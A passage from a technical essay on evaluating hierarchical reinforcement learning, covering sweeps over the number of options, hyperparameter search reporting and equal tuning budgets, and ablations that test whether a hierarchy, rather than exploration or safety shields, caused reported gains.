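$$\frac{\log 0.039}{\log 0.594} \approx 6.2$$

With the original reward, the corresponding figure for eight options is 4.1. Liu and Jing summarise their results by saying that $K$ options are worth roughly $K/2$ independent attempts. For eight options that is about 4, which is much closer to 4.1 than to 6.2.

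An agent won't necessarily use a viable option when a cell has one. At $K = 8$, the high-level policy preferred a necrotic option in 43% of cells even though a viable one was available. With that many options, most of the remaining mistakes were in choosing among them.

Adding options worsened performance in agents whose options explored from the start of training under the −1 reward. The expected number of steps rose from 36.5 with one option to 85.0 with eight. Liu and Jing attribute this to dividing the same amount of experience among more options and giving the high-level policy more options to distinguish.

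### Ending every option at every step

Liu and Jing also tested whether it mattered how long options lasted. They forced each option to end after one step and trained the agents without added exploration under the −1 reward.

| $K$ | Steps with learned termination | Steps when options end every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

The differences are within the uncertainty at every $K$, so the improvement with more options can't have come from options that last longer.

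The results with the original reward are less consistent. Liu and Jing measured these by the average number of steps over the last 100 training episodes. Compared with ending every option at every step, learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% at $K = 2$, made little difference at $K = 4$ and increased it by 11% to 37% at $K = 8$. Liu and Jing write in the abstract that the learned rule "contributes nothing", which is too strong for two options on this measure. The results fit well with the narrower claim that learned termination isn't a reliable source of gains.

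A small example from the paper shows how learned termination can do harm. One option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two tries of the better option both give no reward. Its estimated value is then 0, so a termination rule that compares the estimates keeps the worse option running, even when the high-level policy would choose to explore the better one. The agent never tries the better option again, so it never corrects the estimate. An agent that chooses an option at every step does try it again. The paper also includes an example where staying with the current option helps, because it avoids wasting steps on a bad one.

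### Neural networks and the limits of the result

To test whether the problem was specific to tables, Liu and Jing trained neural networks in two continuous versions of FourRooms, with 50 seeds per setting. In one version, an action moves the agent a fixed distance, with some noise. In the other, it changes the agent's velocity. Options ended at every step.

With one option and no added exploration, the agents averaged 977 and 970 steps, close to the cap of 1,000. Random actions reduced the averages to 299 and 250, and entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, reduced them to 207 and 156. With this regularisation, increasing $K$ from one to eight worsened the averages to 260 and 221. The velocity version used a temperature of 0.5 throughout, so the extreme setting of 0.001 is not the only reason a single option failed.

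This is good supporting evidence, but it is harder to interpret than the table-based results. The averages come from the last 100 training episodes, so they include the effect of random actions. In the fixed-distance version, the entropy condition also raised the temperature from 0.001 to 1, so two things changed at once.

Liu and Jing list two limits of their work. Their test for necrosis requires knowing which actions are acceptable in each state, which is rarely possible in a large environment. The value of an extra option also depends on how much the options' failures overlap, which varies with the training procedure.

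All of Liu and Jing's experiments use one floor plan and a fixed goal. Bacon and colleagues also moved the goal during training and found that option-critic recovered faster than agents without options. Extra options might still help with that kind of change. Liu and Jing also did not vary capacity separately from $K$. Their diagnosis may not apply to the Atari version of option-critic, which already included entropy regularisation because Bacon and colleagues had noticed that its options quickly became deterministic.

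During the frozen evaluation, the high-level policy still picked a random option 10% of the time. This can get an agent with several options out of a cell where its preferred option is stuck, but it has no effect on an agent with only one. The random choices may have exaggerated the benefit of extra options, but they can't explain why a single option did so well once it could explore.

### When the options are continuous

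Some agents choose from a continuous range of options, so they have no $K$, but their designers still decide how varied the options can be. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such agent, H2O2. Its high-level policy outputs either a primitive action or a latent goal, a vector of 32 numbers that encodes an observation for the low-level policy to reach. The designers set the number of dimensions and how strongly training compresses the goals. They trained H2O2 on eight difficult tasks in simulated 3D environments, with five runs per setting.

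Avila Pires and colleagues got better results with 32-dimensional goals than with 16 or 48 dimensions, although they had expected more expressive goals to work better. They also tried five levels of compression, from almost none to the maximum, and performance was worse with less compression. They suggest that a larger or less regular set of goals makes the high-level policy's task harder. This is consistent with the robot-arm experiments of Dwiel and colleagues, where one useless coordinate stopped a two-level agent from learning.

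At the maximum level, compression pushes every goal towards the same random distribution, so the goals might have carried no information. Avila Pires and colleagues tested this by removing the goals. The agents without goals did worse on three of the six tasks where any agent made progress, and about as well on the other three. The goals therefore seem to matter, but these agents also lacked some of H2O2's extra training objectives, and that may explain part of the drop.

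They also checked whether H2O2's size explained its performance. H2O2 has 46 million parameters and their flat baseline has 32 million, so they trained three larger flat agents. The one closest in size to H2O2, with 48 million parameters, did worst of all. A wider one with 68 million matched or beat the original baseline on every task. It beat H2O2 on one task but lost to it on another. A single size-matched network is a weak control for capacity, because how a designer uses the extra parameters can matter more than how many there are.

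The H2O2 experiments also measure duration by the average number of environment steps per high-level decision, $r$. The agent spends a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of its steps continuing an option it has already started. H2O2 agents typically had $r$ between 1 and 2.5, so this fraction was typically between 0 and 60%. Reducing the high-level discount from 0.997 to 0.9 increased the use of options but lowered the return, so frequent use of long options is not evidence that they help.

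### The protocol

1. Train agents with $K = 1$ and a range of larger values, such as 2, 4 and 8.
2. Train each of them with and without extra low-level exploration.
3. Vary capacity separately. In one set of runs, keep the size of each option fixed, so that the total grows with $K$. In another, keep the total fixed at the size of the largest agent, so that agents with fewer options have larger ones.
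4. For the smallest and largest $K$ above 1, add runs in which every option ends after one step.
5. Freeze the policies and evaluate them with exploration off at both levels.
6. Report how often the agent uses each option and how long each one lasts.

If the curve flattens when the options can explore, the extra options were probably compensating for poor exploration. If it flattens when the total size is fixed, capacity is the more likely explanation. If it looks the same when every option ends after one step, the gain doesn't depend on behaviours that last several steps. A curve that still rises under the first two controls, but flattens when every option ends after one step, is good evidence for temporal abstraction.

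With four values of $K$ and ten seeds, the first three steps take 140 runs on one task, because the largest agent is the same in both capacity conditions. The runs with forced termination add 40 if they use the first capacity setting. An author with less computing power could start with 40 runs, testing one and eight options, each with and without exploration. In FourRooms, these four conditions are enough to show that a single option can match eight.

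Exploration needs tuning at $K = 1$, because a badly tuned one-option agent would make any larger $K$ look good. If the method has a termination penalty, the author should also state whether it stayed fixed as $K$ changed. For a continuous option space, the sweep varies the number of dimensions and the strength of compression instead of $K$.

Averaging option usage across runs can hide option collapse. In ten runs of option-critic with four options, Chunduru and Precup found that different options dominated in different runs, so each option's average share was close to 25%. The collapse was visible only in the standard deviations, which were 27 to 33 percentage points, compared with 17 to 19 for their own method. Ranking the options within each run before averaging avoids this problem, as Kamat and Precup did by plotting the more-used and less-used option separately.

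A sweep over $K$ should also include the runs that fail to learn, at whatever score they reached, and report how many there were, because a higher failure rate may be the main effect of adding options. When Chunduru and Precup tested their method with eight options, they left some of the ten runs out of the learning curve because those runs did not converge in time. They disclosed this and warned that the comparison was not fully fair.

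## Reporting and matching the hyperparameter search

An experiment that compares two agents also compares how well each one was tuned. A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or a search program fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the subgoal horizon. A configuration is one value for every hyperparameter, and a trial is one training run with one configuration. The best of many trials tends to score higher than the best of a few, so readers need to know how many trials a result was chosen from.

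### How a larger search raises the score

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this effect. Suppose an author draws $n$ configurations at random, trains an agent with each and keeps the best score, $V_n^*$. If $V$ is the score of a single random configuration, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right)$$

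The first term in the brackets is the chance that all $n$ trials score $v$ or less. Subtracting the chance that they all score less than $v$ leaves the chance that the best score is exactly $v$.

Suppose a random configuration scores 20, 40, 60 or 80 with equal chance. One trial scores 50 on average. With four trials, the best score is 20 with probability 1/256, 40 with probability 15/256, 60 with probability 65/256 and 80 with probability 175/256, so its expected value is

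$$\frac{20 \cdot 1 + 40 \cdot 15 + 60 \cdot 65 + 80 \cdot 175}{256} = \frac{18520}{256} \approx 72.3$$

If one author runs a single trial of a method and another runs four trials of the same method, the second author's results will look 22 points better on average.

The meaning of this gap depends on why the scores differ. If they differ because of the four learning rates, the tuned agent is better and will score well again, but its advantage comes from the search. If they differ only by luck, such as the network's random starting weights, the advantage disappears when the author retrains the chosen configuration, because it still scores 50 on average.

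In this example, further trials soon stop giving an advantage, because a quarter of all configurations reach the top score. Hierarchical agents often fail completely with the wrong settings, so we should also consider a method that works with only one configuration in 20.

| Trials | Expected best score, if each trial scores 20, 40, 60 or 80 | Chance of at least one success, if 1 configuration in 20 works |
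|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 68.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 72.3 | 19% |
| 6 | 76.1 | 26% |
| 24 | 80.0 | 71% |
| 72 | 80.0 | 98% |
| 108 | 80.0 | 99.6% |

In the last column, going from 6 trials to 72 turns a method that will probably fail into one that will almost certainly succeed.

Card and colleagues also show that which method performs better can depend on the size of the search. They tuned two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, with 50 random configurations each. The logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did with more. A claim that either classifier is better is therefore correct only for a given search budget.

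Drawing this curve takes no extra training, because the scores from 50 random trials are enough to estimate the expected best for every $n$ up to 50. A complete grid works too, if one treats each configuration as equally likely. The formula doesn't apply to manual search, where each choice depends on the results so far.

### Counting the search for a hierarchical agent

Every setting that a hierarchy adds multiplies the number of configurations. An author who tries 3 goal spaces, 4 horizons and, for each of the two levels, 3 learning rates tests $3 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 108$ configurations. A flat agent with the same 3 learning rates has 3. If 1 configuration in 20 works for each agent, the author will almost certainly find a good hierarchical agent but has only a 14% chance of finding a good flat one.

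An author can create this imbalance unintentionally by trying a similar number of values for every setting. Readers can easily miss it when a paper reports only the selected values.

In *Learning Abstract Options*, Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018) report enough detail to count part of their hyperparameter search. They extended option-critic to three levels, so that high-level options choose among lower-level options, which choose the actions. They compared this agent with ordinary option-critic and a flat agent on two small problems. One was a version of FourRooms in which the start and goal change every episode. The other was a chain of six states in which the agent earns the full reward only if it visits the far end before returning.

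Their appendix lists the same values for both problems:

| Setting | Flat agent | Option-critic | Three-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the policy or options | 6 values | 3 values | 3 values |
| Learning rate of the termination rule | None | 4 values | 4 values |
| Learning rate of the value estimates | Not listed separately | 2 values | 2 values |
| Number of options | None | 3 values | Fixed at two per level |
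| Configurations, if they ran every combination | 6 | 72 | 24 |

Riemer and colleagues listed three times as many configurations for option-critic, the main competing method, as for the proposed method, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the three-level agent's lead over it, at least in FourRooms. They also gave option-critic more options in total, which is another sign that they took this comparison seriously.

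The flat agent is a weaker comparison because its search covered 6 configurations rather than 24. Its best learning rates, 0.01 and 0.25, were well inside the range searched, so a wider range would probably not have helped. But a flat agent of this type also learns value estimates, so it could have had a separate learning rate for them, as the other two agents did.

The counts are correct only if Riemer and colleagues ran every combination, which they don't state. They also don't state how many seeds they used per configuration during tuning, or whether they used new seeds for the published curves (50 in FourRooms and 10 in the chain).

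Two other details suggest that the search was larger than the list. In the chain problem, the three-level agent's chosen learning rates were 1.0 for the options and 10.0 for termination, but the largest listed values are 0.5 and 1.0. Either the authors tried values they didn't list or the appendix contains a mistake. For the same problem, they chose temperatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 for the agents with one, two and three levels, but didn't list the temperatures they tried. If they tried all three with every agent, the totals triple to 18, 216 and 72. This omission is important because temperature played a part in the failures of single options that Liu and Jing found in FourRooms.

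The paper could fill most of these gaps with a sentence each. It is still more open than many, because it lists more than the chosen values, which makes this arithmetic possible.

### What to report

A record of the search should contain:

- every setting that varied, with its range or list of values
- the search method: a grid, random draws, an adaptive program or adjustment by hand
- the number of configurations, the seeds per configuration and the length of each trial
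- the rule that picked the winner
- the seeds for tuning and the seeds for the final results
- versions of the method that the authors tried and dropped
- any chosen value that lies at the end of its range
- the source of each setting that the authors took from earlier work

Omi and colleagues recommend several of these items in their study of 160,000 training runs, and add the settings that affect performance most.

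Dropped versions belong on the list because each one was another chance at a good score. In the example with four equally likely scores, an author who tries three versions of a method with four configurations each has run 12 trials. Even if the versions are equally good, the expected best score rises from 72.3 with four trials to 79.4 with 12.

Manual search is the hardest to describe. Card and colleagues call it the least reproducible method because different people make different decisions. Researchers who search manually can still count the training runs in their logs and report the total.

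Which configuration is best can depend on the selection rule. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with DQN, a flat agent, learning to balance a pole on a cart. Of four step sizes (learning rates), $2^{-9}$ had the highest average return, $2^{-10}$ had the best successful runs and $2^{-7}$ had the least severe failures. Each suits a different purpose, so "the best step size" is ambiguous unless the author gives the selection rule.

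If the chosen value is at the end of the range tested, a better one may lie outside it, but this often happens by chance when few values are tested. If three values are equally good, the chosen one will be at an end two times out of three, and with only two values it always will be. In FourRooms, Riemer and colleagues found that option-critic did best with 4 options, the lowest number they tried. That is a good reason to test 1 and 2 as well, though it isn't strong evidence that the range was bad.

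For larger searches, Omi and colleagues use a test that allows for chance. They count the trials in which at least one setting falls within 5% of either end of its range, then compare the top 10% of trials with all trials. For CQL, one of their ten algorithms, the share was 83.3% among the top trials, which would look alarming if it were not already 78.5% among all trials. That increase was the largest of any algorithm they list, and the median increase was 0.1 percentage points, so good configurations weren't concentrated at the edges.

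### Tuning seeds and test seeds

A seed initializes the random number generator, so it determines the network's starting weights and the agent's random exploration. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend tuning hyperparameters on one set of seeds and measuring the result on another. They found that papers rarely report which seeds they used for each purpose, and that the best hyperparameters can depend strongly on the tuning seeds.

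In the earlier example, four configurations are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The winner's score averages 72.3 on the tuning seeds but 50 on new seeds, so an author who publishes the tuning score overstates the method by about 22 points. This error grows with the number of configurations, so comparing tuning scores favors the method with the larger search.

Using more seeds during tuning also reduces the chance of picking a poor configuration, but the number needed can be high. With default settings on the pole-balancing task, about 70% of DQN's runs had a return near 20 and the rest had one near 250, so the true average was about 89. With three seeds, all three runs would have a return near 20 about a third of the time, and a researcher would conclude that the configuration doesn't work.

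Patterson and colleagues measured how often this kind of noise leads to a wrong conclusion. They ran four algorithms in six small environments, with 250 runs of every configuration, to establish the correct ranking. They simulated 10,000 papers that each used fewer runs. With three runs per configuration, the chance of publishing a wrong ranking was between 7% and 54%, depending on the environment. With 30 runs it was still 22% in the worst environment, and with 100 it was at most 1%.

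These problems are small for flat agents, and a paper that makes a wrong claim about four algorithms may still be right about the two that matter. But hierarchical agents also tend to either solve a task or fail, and papers often test them with three to ten seeds, so a small difference between two tuned agents is weak evidence.

Extra seeds can't replace a hyperparameter search. Omi and colleagues studied 731 pairs of an algorithm and a dataset, and found that results varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of the pairs, or 83% after removing outliers. Running 50 seeds of an untuned baseline gives a precise estimate of its performance with those settings, but doesn't show how well it would perform if tuned.

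### Measuring which settings matter

A paper can also report how sensitive a method is to each hyperparameter. Later authors can then see which ones to tune, and reviewers can better judge whether the search covered the important ones.

Omi and colleagues use the rank correlation $\rho_h$ between a setting $h$ and the score. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the score rises or falls as the setting increases. They convert it into a share of the total:

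$$s_h = \frac{|\rho_h|}{\sum_j |\rho_j|}$$

Most algorithms depended mainly on one to three settings, but these often changed between datasets. On Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On continuous control tasks, another setting often mattered most, such as the discount factor for BCQ. Eimer and colleagues used a different method, which splits the variation in performance among the settings. They similarly found that one or two settings dominated in each environment, but not the same ones everywhere. They recommend tuning as many settings as possible, since an author can't know in advance which ones are safe to ignore.

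The rank correlation can miss the importance of a setting whose best value is in the middle of its range, which is a serious weakness for hierarchical agents. The horizon sweeps in *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* show this. For an ant in a giant maze, success was 4%, 39%, 73%, 58% and 26% at horizons of 5, 10, 25, 50 and 75 steps. The rank correlation between horizon and average success is only 0.30, even though changing the horizon from 5 to 25 steps raises success from 4% to 73%. For a humanoid in a large maze, success rose only from 45% to 50% as the horizon went from 25 to 150 steps, yet the rank correlation is 0.90.

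So a low correlation is not evidence that the horizon is unimportant. Authors should also report the gap between the best and worst values, which is 69 points for the ant and 5 for the humanoid, and ideally plot the whole curve.

### Settings that come from earlier work

Many authors tune very little and copy most settings from the methods they build on. This keeps their own search small but can hide the earlier search that produced those settings, as Hessel and colleagues warned.

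In *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, Jawaid (2026) openly reports not tuning the proposed method, HiQC, for each domain. HiQC learns from a fixed dataset, and its low-level policy outputs several actions at a time. Its high-level settings come from HIQL and its low-level settings from an earlier method, QC. Jawaid explains that comparing nine methods on nine tasks with four seeds required more than 300 trained models, which left no computing budget for that tuning.

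HiQC nevertheless uses a horizon of 10 steps for robot-arm tasks, 25 for the point-mass and ant mazes, and 100 for the humanoid mazes. "Not tuned per domain" fairly describes Jawaid's own work, but somebody still fitted these values to the domains. A record of design choices should name the paper where each value originated and, if reported, the tasks it was tuned on.

Copying settings can also make a comparison a stricter test of the new method. Jawaid ran each baseline with the published settings its authors chose for it, while most of HiQC's settings were chosen for other methods. HiQC still had the highest average success rate, 53% against 42% for HIQL, and heavy tuning is not a plausible explanation for this lead.

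Jawaid also discloses one exception. In the "scene" task, where a robot arm manipulates several objects, HiQC needed a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ instead of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for stable training, along with two other changes. All three changes came from checks in the same environments that supply the published result. HiQC scored 65% on this task and HIQL 41%. Even if HiQC had only matched HIQL here, its overall average would have been about 50%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the extra tuning.

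One inherited value is harder to trace. For the ant mazes, the appendix lists action sequences of length 5 for the baseline, QC, but length 2 for HiQC, without explaining the difference. The 2 may come from another source. A column listing the source of each setting would have made this clear.

CARL, the method in the horizon sweeps above, adds to HIQL a training objective with two settings, a weight and a temperature. The appendix states that both were tuned for all algorithms through "hyperparameter sweeps of equal effort", but it gives no ranges or trial counts, so a reader can't check what "equal" means. The phrase can't cover the comparison with ordinary HIQL, which has neither setting, so it presumably refers to the variants of CARL in the ablations. Ordinary HIQL kept its original settings, while CARL's weight took a different value for each of three groups of tasks.

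The paper handles the size of the subgoal representation much better. HIQL represents each subgoal with 10 numbers, and CARL uses 100. This could have given CARL an advantage unrelated to its new objective, so the paper also tests HIQL with 100. The larger size raised HIQL's success rate on one puzzle task from 12% to 63%, above CARL's 46%, but lowered it from 46% to 22% in the giant point-mass maze. CARL still had the highest score on 17 of 22 tasks when compared with both versions of HIQL.

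This check is convincing and takes little effort, and other papers can do the same. A paper that changes an inherited setting for its new method can also run the baseline with the new value. The puzzle result shows why this is worth doing, because the old value lowered the baseline's result there by 51 points.

On image-based versions of the tasks, with no further hyperparameter tuning, CARL beat HIQL on 13 of the 14 where their scores differed, though with only four seeds and sometimes by small margins. Because these results were not used to choose the weight and temperature, they are better evidence than another result on the tuning tasks would be.

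### What an equal budget means

Most people would agree that two methods should get equal tuning, but there are several ways to measure it.

**Equal trials** gives each method the same number of configurations, such as 50, and is easy to carry out and report. Those trials cover a flat agent's few settings much more thoroughly than a hierarchical agent's many, which is arguably unfair to the hierarchical agent. But anyone who uses the hierarchical agent will also have more settings to tune, so it makes sense for the comparison to include that difficulty.

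**Equal compute** gives each method the same processor time. If a hierarchical agent takes twice as long to train as a flat agent, 25 of its trials take as much processor time as 50 of the flat agent's. Card and colleagues measured budgets this way for three versions of a sentiment classifier. The one with simple word vectors was best for budgets under 2 hours. Adding a pretrained language model without further training was best between about 6 hours and a day, and training that model further was best with larger budgets, such as 10 days. For a physical robot, the number of environment steps may be a better unit than processor time, because the robot's time is scarcer.

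A **fixed-defaults** comparison gives each method one configuration and no tuning on the new task. This is the right comparison for users who can't tune, but the result depends on who chose the defaults. If an author spent months fitting a hierarchical agent's defaults to ant mazes, testing it on another ant maze without tuning doesn't make the tuning budgets equal.

A fourth option, used for the 108 and 3 configurations, is to try the same number of values for every setting. The total budget then multiplies with each added setting, which makes this design hard to defend for the main comparison, even though it seems even-handed.

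Equal compute is the best default for a paper that claims its method performs better, because it accounts for both the extra settings and the longer training. The flat agent's search should cover more than the learning rate, for example its exploration noise and network size. Authors can also plot the expected best score against compute for both methods. If the curves cross, the paper should report where. If one method leads throughout, the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of budget.

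### When a full search costs too much

One objection is that few groups have enough computing power for this. Running 108 configurations with 10 seeds each takes 1,080 runs. At two processor-days per run, as in Gehring and colleagues' experiment, that is about six processor-years for one method on one task. Eimer and colleagues give a similar warning about grid searches, since seven settings with three values each already need 2,187 runs.

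The objection applies to running a larger search, not to reporting the search already run. Card and colleagues stress that their recommendations concern reporting and require no additional experiments. Ranges, trial counts and seeds are usually in the author's files already.

The search can also use far fewer runs than a full grid. Omi and colleagues found that, on continuous control tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of algorithms took more trials to settle, so a search of this size is better for finding a good configuration than for ranking algorithms that perform similarly. Among the top quarter of configurations, the differences were about as large as those between seeds, so using many runs to separate the best from the second best gains little. An author could run 50 random configurations with one seed each and then retrain the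 best one with 10 new seeds, which takes 60 runs per method instead of 1,080.

These figures come from flat agents that learn from fixed datasets, and hierarchical agents may need more trials. If only 1 configuration in 20 works, 50 trials have about a 92% chance of including at least one that works, but 25 trials have only a 72% chance.

Search programs can further reduce the computation needed. Eimer and colleagues report that these programs matched or beat grid search with less than a twelfth of the budget. DEHB, the most stable one in their early tests, trains many configurations briefly and continues only with the promising ones. Random search with the same budget of 10 full runs was less dependable. On one pendulum task with three settings to tune, its average score was 401, with a standard deviation of 363, against 117 for the best single run from a 125-run sweep (lower is better).

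Stopping trials early is risky for hierarchical agents because the high-level policy may learn little until the low-level policy becomes competent. A search program that compared agents early in training would have selected the HIRO variant that started faster and then levelled off. Authors who use early stopping should check a few of the rejected configurations with full-length runs.

Patterson and colleagues propose a design that saves runs by choosing one configuration for all environments:

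1. Run every configuration in every environment a few times.
2. Convert each score into the fraction of all runs in that environment that did worse, so that scores from different environments are comparable.
3. Pick the configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Run that configuration many more times, such as 100, in each environment.

Testing 108 configurations three times in each of six environments, then running the selected configuration 100 times in each, takes 2,544 runs. Tuning separately in each environment with 30 runs per configuration would take 19,440. Three runs can be enough because averaging across environments cancels some of the noise.

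The choice between tuning for each environment and tuning once for all of them also changes what the experiment measures. When Patterson and colleagues tuned a deep Q-learning agent separately for each environment, it looked reliable. With one configuration for all six, it did worse than random actions in two of them. A hierarchical method that needs a horizon of 10 for a robot arm and 100 for a humanoid would probably also do poorly with a single configuration. That result is useful to someone with a new task, but it doesn't mean the method can't solve the tasks when tuned for each one. The paper should therefore state which kind of tuning it used.

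For baselines, the improvement that takes the least compute is to use better defaults. Omi and colleagues pooled the top 10% of trials from earlier environments and took the median value of each numerical hyperparameter. They then tested these defaults in 25 environments not used to choose them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the policy that generated the data, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 0.47 with a software library's defaults to 0.70. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults achieved about half of the gain from full tuning without any trials on the new task. Flat agents used as baselines often have earlier trials to pool, although a new hierarchical method has none.

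## Testing whether the hierarchy caused the gain

A comparison with an equally tuned flat agent is fair, but it doesn't show what caused the result. The usual ablation deletes the high-level policy and trains what is left, but this also removes several other things.

Removing the high-level policy from the robot with the tray leaves nothing to set subgoals, so the agent loses the intrinsic reward along with the designer's x,y hint. It also loses one of its two networks and the ten-step reward sums that the high-level policy trained on.

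Its exploration changes too. In open space, 100 half-metre moves in independent random directions take the robot about $0.5\sqrt{100} = 5$ metres from its starting point (as a root mean square). If it holds each direction for ten moves, the distance is $5\sqrt{10} \approx 16$ metres. So a flat robot may never find the doorway because it lacks the hierarchy, because it lacks the hint, or just because it changes direction too often.

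### A driving study that removed too much

In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) trained a simulated car to handle dangerous highway situations. A learned high-level policy picks manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking hard. A fixed controller called the pilot turns each manoeuvre into steering and acceleration, and a safety shield stops actions that risk a collision or would take the car off the road.

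In a scenario where the car ahead slows down, this agent reached its goal in more than 95% of episodes after 200,000 training steps. In the ablation, the agent output steering and acceleration directly. After a million steps in the same scenario, it collided less often but drove off the road in nearly every episode and never reached the goal. Abdelhamid and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is critical.

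However, their ablation also removed the pilot and the part of the shield that controls sideways movement, and it replaced a short list of manoeuvres with two continuous numbers. They disclose all of this and explain that the sideways shield can't work without the hierarchy. But that shield is meant to keep the car on the road, and the flat agent failed by leaving the road, so the missing shield could explain the failure.

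Another of their results suggests that the pilot and shield accounted for much of the agent's success. An untrained agent that chose at random reached the goal in 53% of the test scenarios with a slowing car ahead. The learning algorithm also mattered, since PPO, a widely used algorithm, reached the goal in under 1% of episodes in the single-scenario test even with the hierarchy in place.

Four extra variants would separate these effects:

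- **Manoeuvres without the shield.** If this agent also leaves the road, the shield was doing the work.
- **A new manoeuvre at every time step.** This keeps the pilot and the shield, and tests whether the agent benefits from committing to a manoeuvre.
- **A short list of steering and acceleration values, without the pilot.** If this agent learns, the continuous action space was the obstacle.
- **Continuous control with a different shield.** A filter could correct any steering command that is about to take the car off the road.

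With ten seeds each, these take 40 runs. They should cover more than one scenario, including some that the original study left out. Abdelhamid and colleagues excluded scenarios that required a lane change with less than 6.5 seconds to decide, because the pilot needs that long. A flat agent might have an advantage in those scenarios.

### Separating exploration from learning

Researchers have long known about this problem. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) re-examined a common result in the four-room grid world, where agents learned faster after they acquired options for walking to the doorways. Those agents had built their options with experience replay, which stores past steps and trains on them again. Jong and colleagues gave a flat agent the same number of replay updates and no options. It improved as much as the agents with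 options, averaged over 50 runs.

They also found that good options can slow learning. An agent with perfect doorway options from the start did worse than one without them, because every option it chose at random carried it to a doorway, at least five steps from the goal. The options did help when the agent couldn't use them in the room with the goal, but setting that restriction requires knowing where the goal is.

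Most agents now use experience replay, with or without a hierarchy, so replay no longer explains why hierarchical and flat agents perform differently. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues looked for another explanation. They used four tasks with a simulated ant: walking through a U-shaped maze, pushing a block out of the way, and pushing a small block to a target, both with and without a maze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with five seeds, and the hierarchical agents used a horizon of $c = 10$. The hierarchical agents did well, while the flat ones made almost no progress.

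Nachum and colleagues gave HIRO separate horizons for training and exploration. The training horizon sets how many steps of reward go into each high-level example, and the exploration horizon sets how long the agent pursues a subgoal while it collects experience. The training horizon had to be greater than 1 in the maze and in the task with the block in the way, but its effect otherwise showed no clear pattern. A longer exploration horizon tended to help on every task except the maze. Even an agent that changed its subgoal at every step made some progress, so how long the agent kept each subgoal couldn't explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

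Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 30% of its training data from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own, a ratio they chose by tuning. If the hierarchy makes learning easier, the shadow agent should still fail, because it has to learn from joint torques instead of subgoals. If the hierarchy mainly collects better experience, the shadow agent should do well.

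It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the maze, provided it also trained on multi-step rewards. These add up the rewards from $n$ steps before estimating the rest of the return:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} R_{t+k} + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+n}, \pi(s_{t+n}))$$

The best setting was $n = 3$. Multi-step rewards didn't help a flat agent that had only its own experience.

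Applying $\gamma$ only once per $n$ steps lengthens the effective horizon, as in an uncorrected horizon sweep. Here, the horizon grows from 100 steps to 300 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This may account for some of the benefit that Nachum and colleagues credit to multi-step rewards, and a second set of runs with $\gamma^n$ would show how much.

The shadow agent still needed a hierarchical agent to collect part of its data. To remove that dependence, Nachum and colleagues designed two exploration schemes in which no policy sets subgoals for another:

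- **Explore & Exploit** has one policy that trains on the task reward and another that practises reaching random goals. Every few steps, the agent picks which one acts, choosing the practising policy 20% of the time.
- **Switching Ensemble** has five policies that all train on the task reward, and every few steps the agent picks one at random.

Both schemes used multi-step rewards, and each matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push the small block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when a block was in the way. Switching policies at every step was almost always worse than keeping one for longer.

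Nachum and colleagues concluded that the hierarchy's main benefit on these tasks was better exploration. The evidence for this is good, but it depends on their choice of goal space. The hierarchical agents were given x,y subgoals and never had to find a useful goal space, so the experiments can't show whether a hierarchy would help with that. The goal-reaching policy in Explore & Exploit was presumably trained in the same coordinates, in which case it also benefited from the designers' choice. Switching Ensemble had no goals, so its three successes are stronger evidence that a flat agent can succeed without being given a goal space.

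The new schemes were also more complex than an ordinary flat agent because they used separate networks. When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks into one network with several outputs, HIRO and both flat schemes performed worse. The lack of separate networks could therefore explain part of an ordinary flat baseline's failure.

Five seeds are also too few to establish that two agents perform equally. If success rates vary by 20 percentage points between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a margin of error of at least 25 points. The results show that agents can solve these tasks without a hierarchy, but a hierarchy could still give a moderate advantage.

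### When the extra rewards need the hierarchy

The ant experiments don't test the extra rewards that some hierarchies give to each option. Henaff and colleagues did this in their work on Scalable Option Learning (SOL), by training four kinds of agent:

- a flat agent with the task reward
- a flat agent with the task reward plus the option rewards, weighted by grid search
- a hierarchical agent with the task reward alone
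- SOL, a hierarchical agent whose options each have their own reward

One of their tasks shows why the combination might matter. In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to collect gold worth 1 point a piece or leave by a staircase worth 20. Collecting gold until time runs out and going straight to the stairs each give 20 points. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then leave, for 28 points. SOL had one option rewarded for collecting gold and another rewarded for being at the stairs. It came close to 28, while the other three agents scored between 20 and 23.

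In a maze where the agent must first move away from its goal, SOL succeeded about 70% of the time and the other three never did. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, SOL scored clearly higher after 30 billion steps than the other three, which had similar scores.

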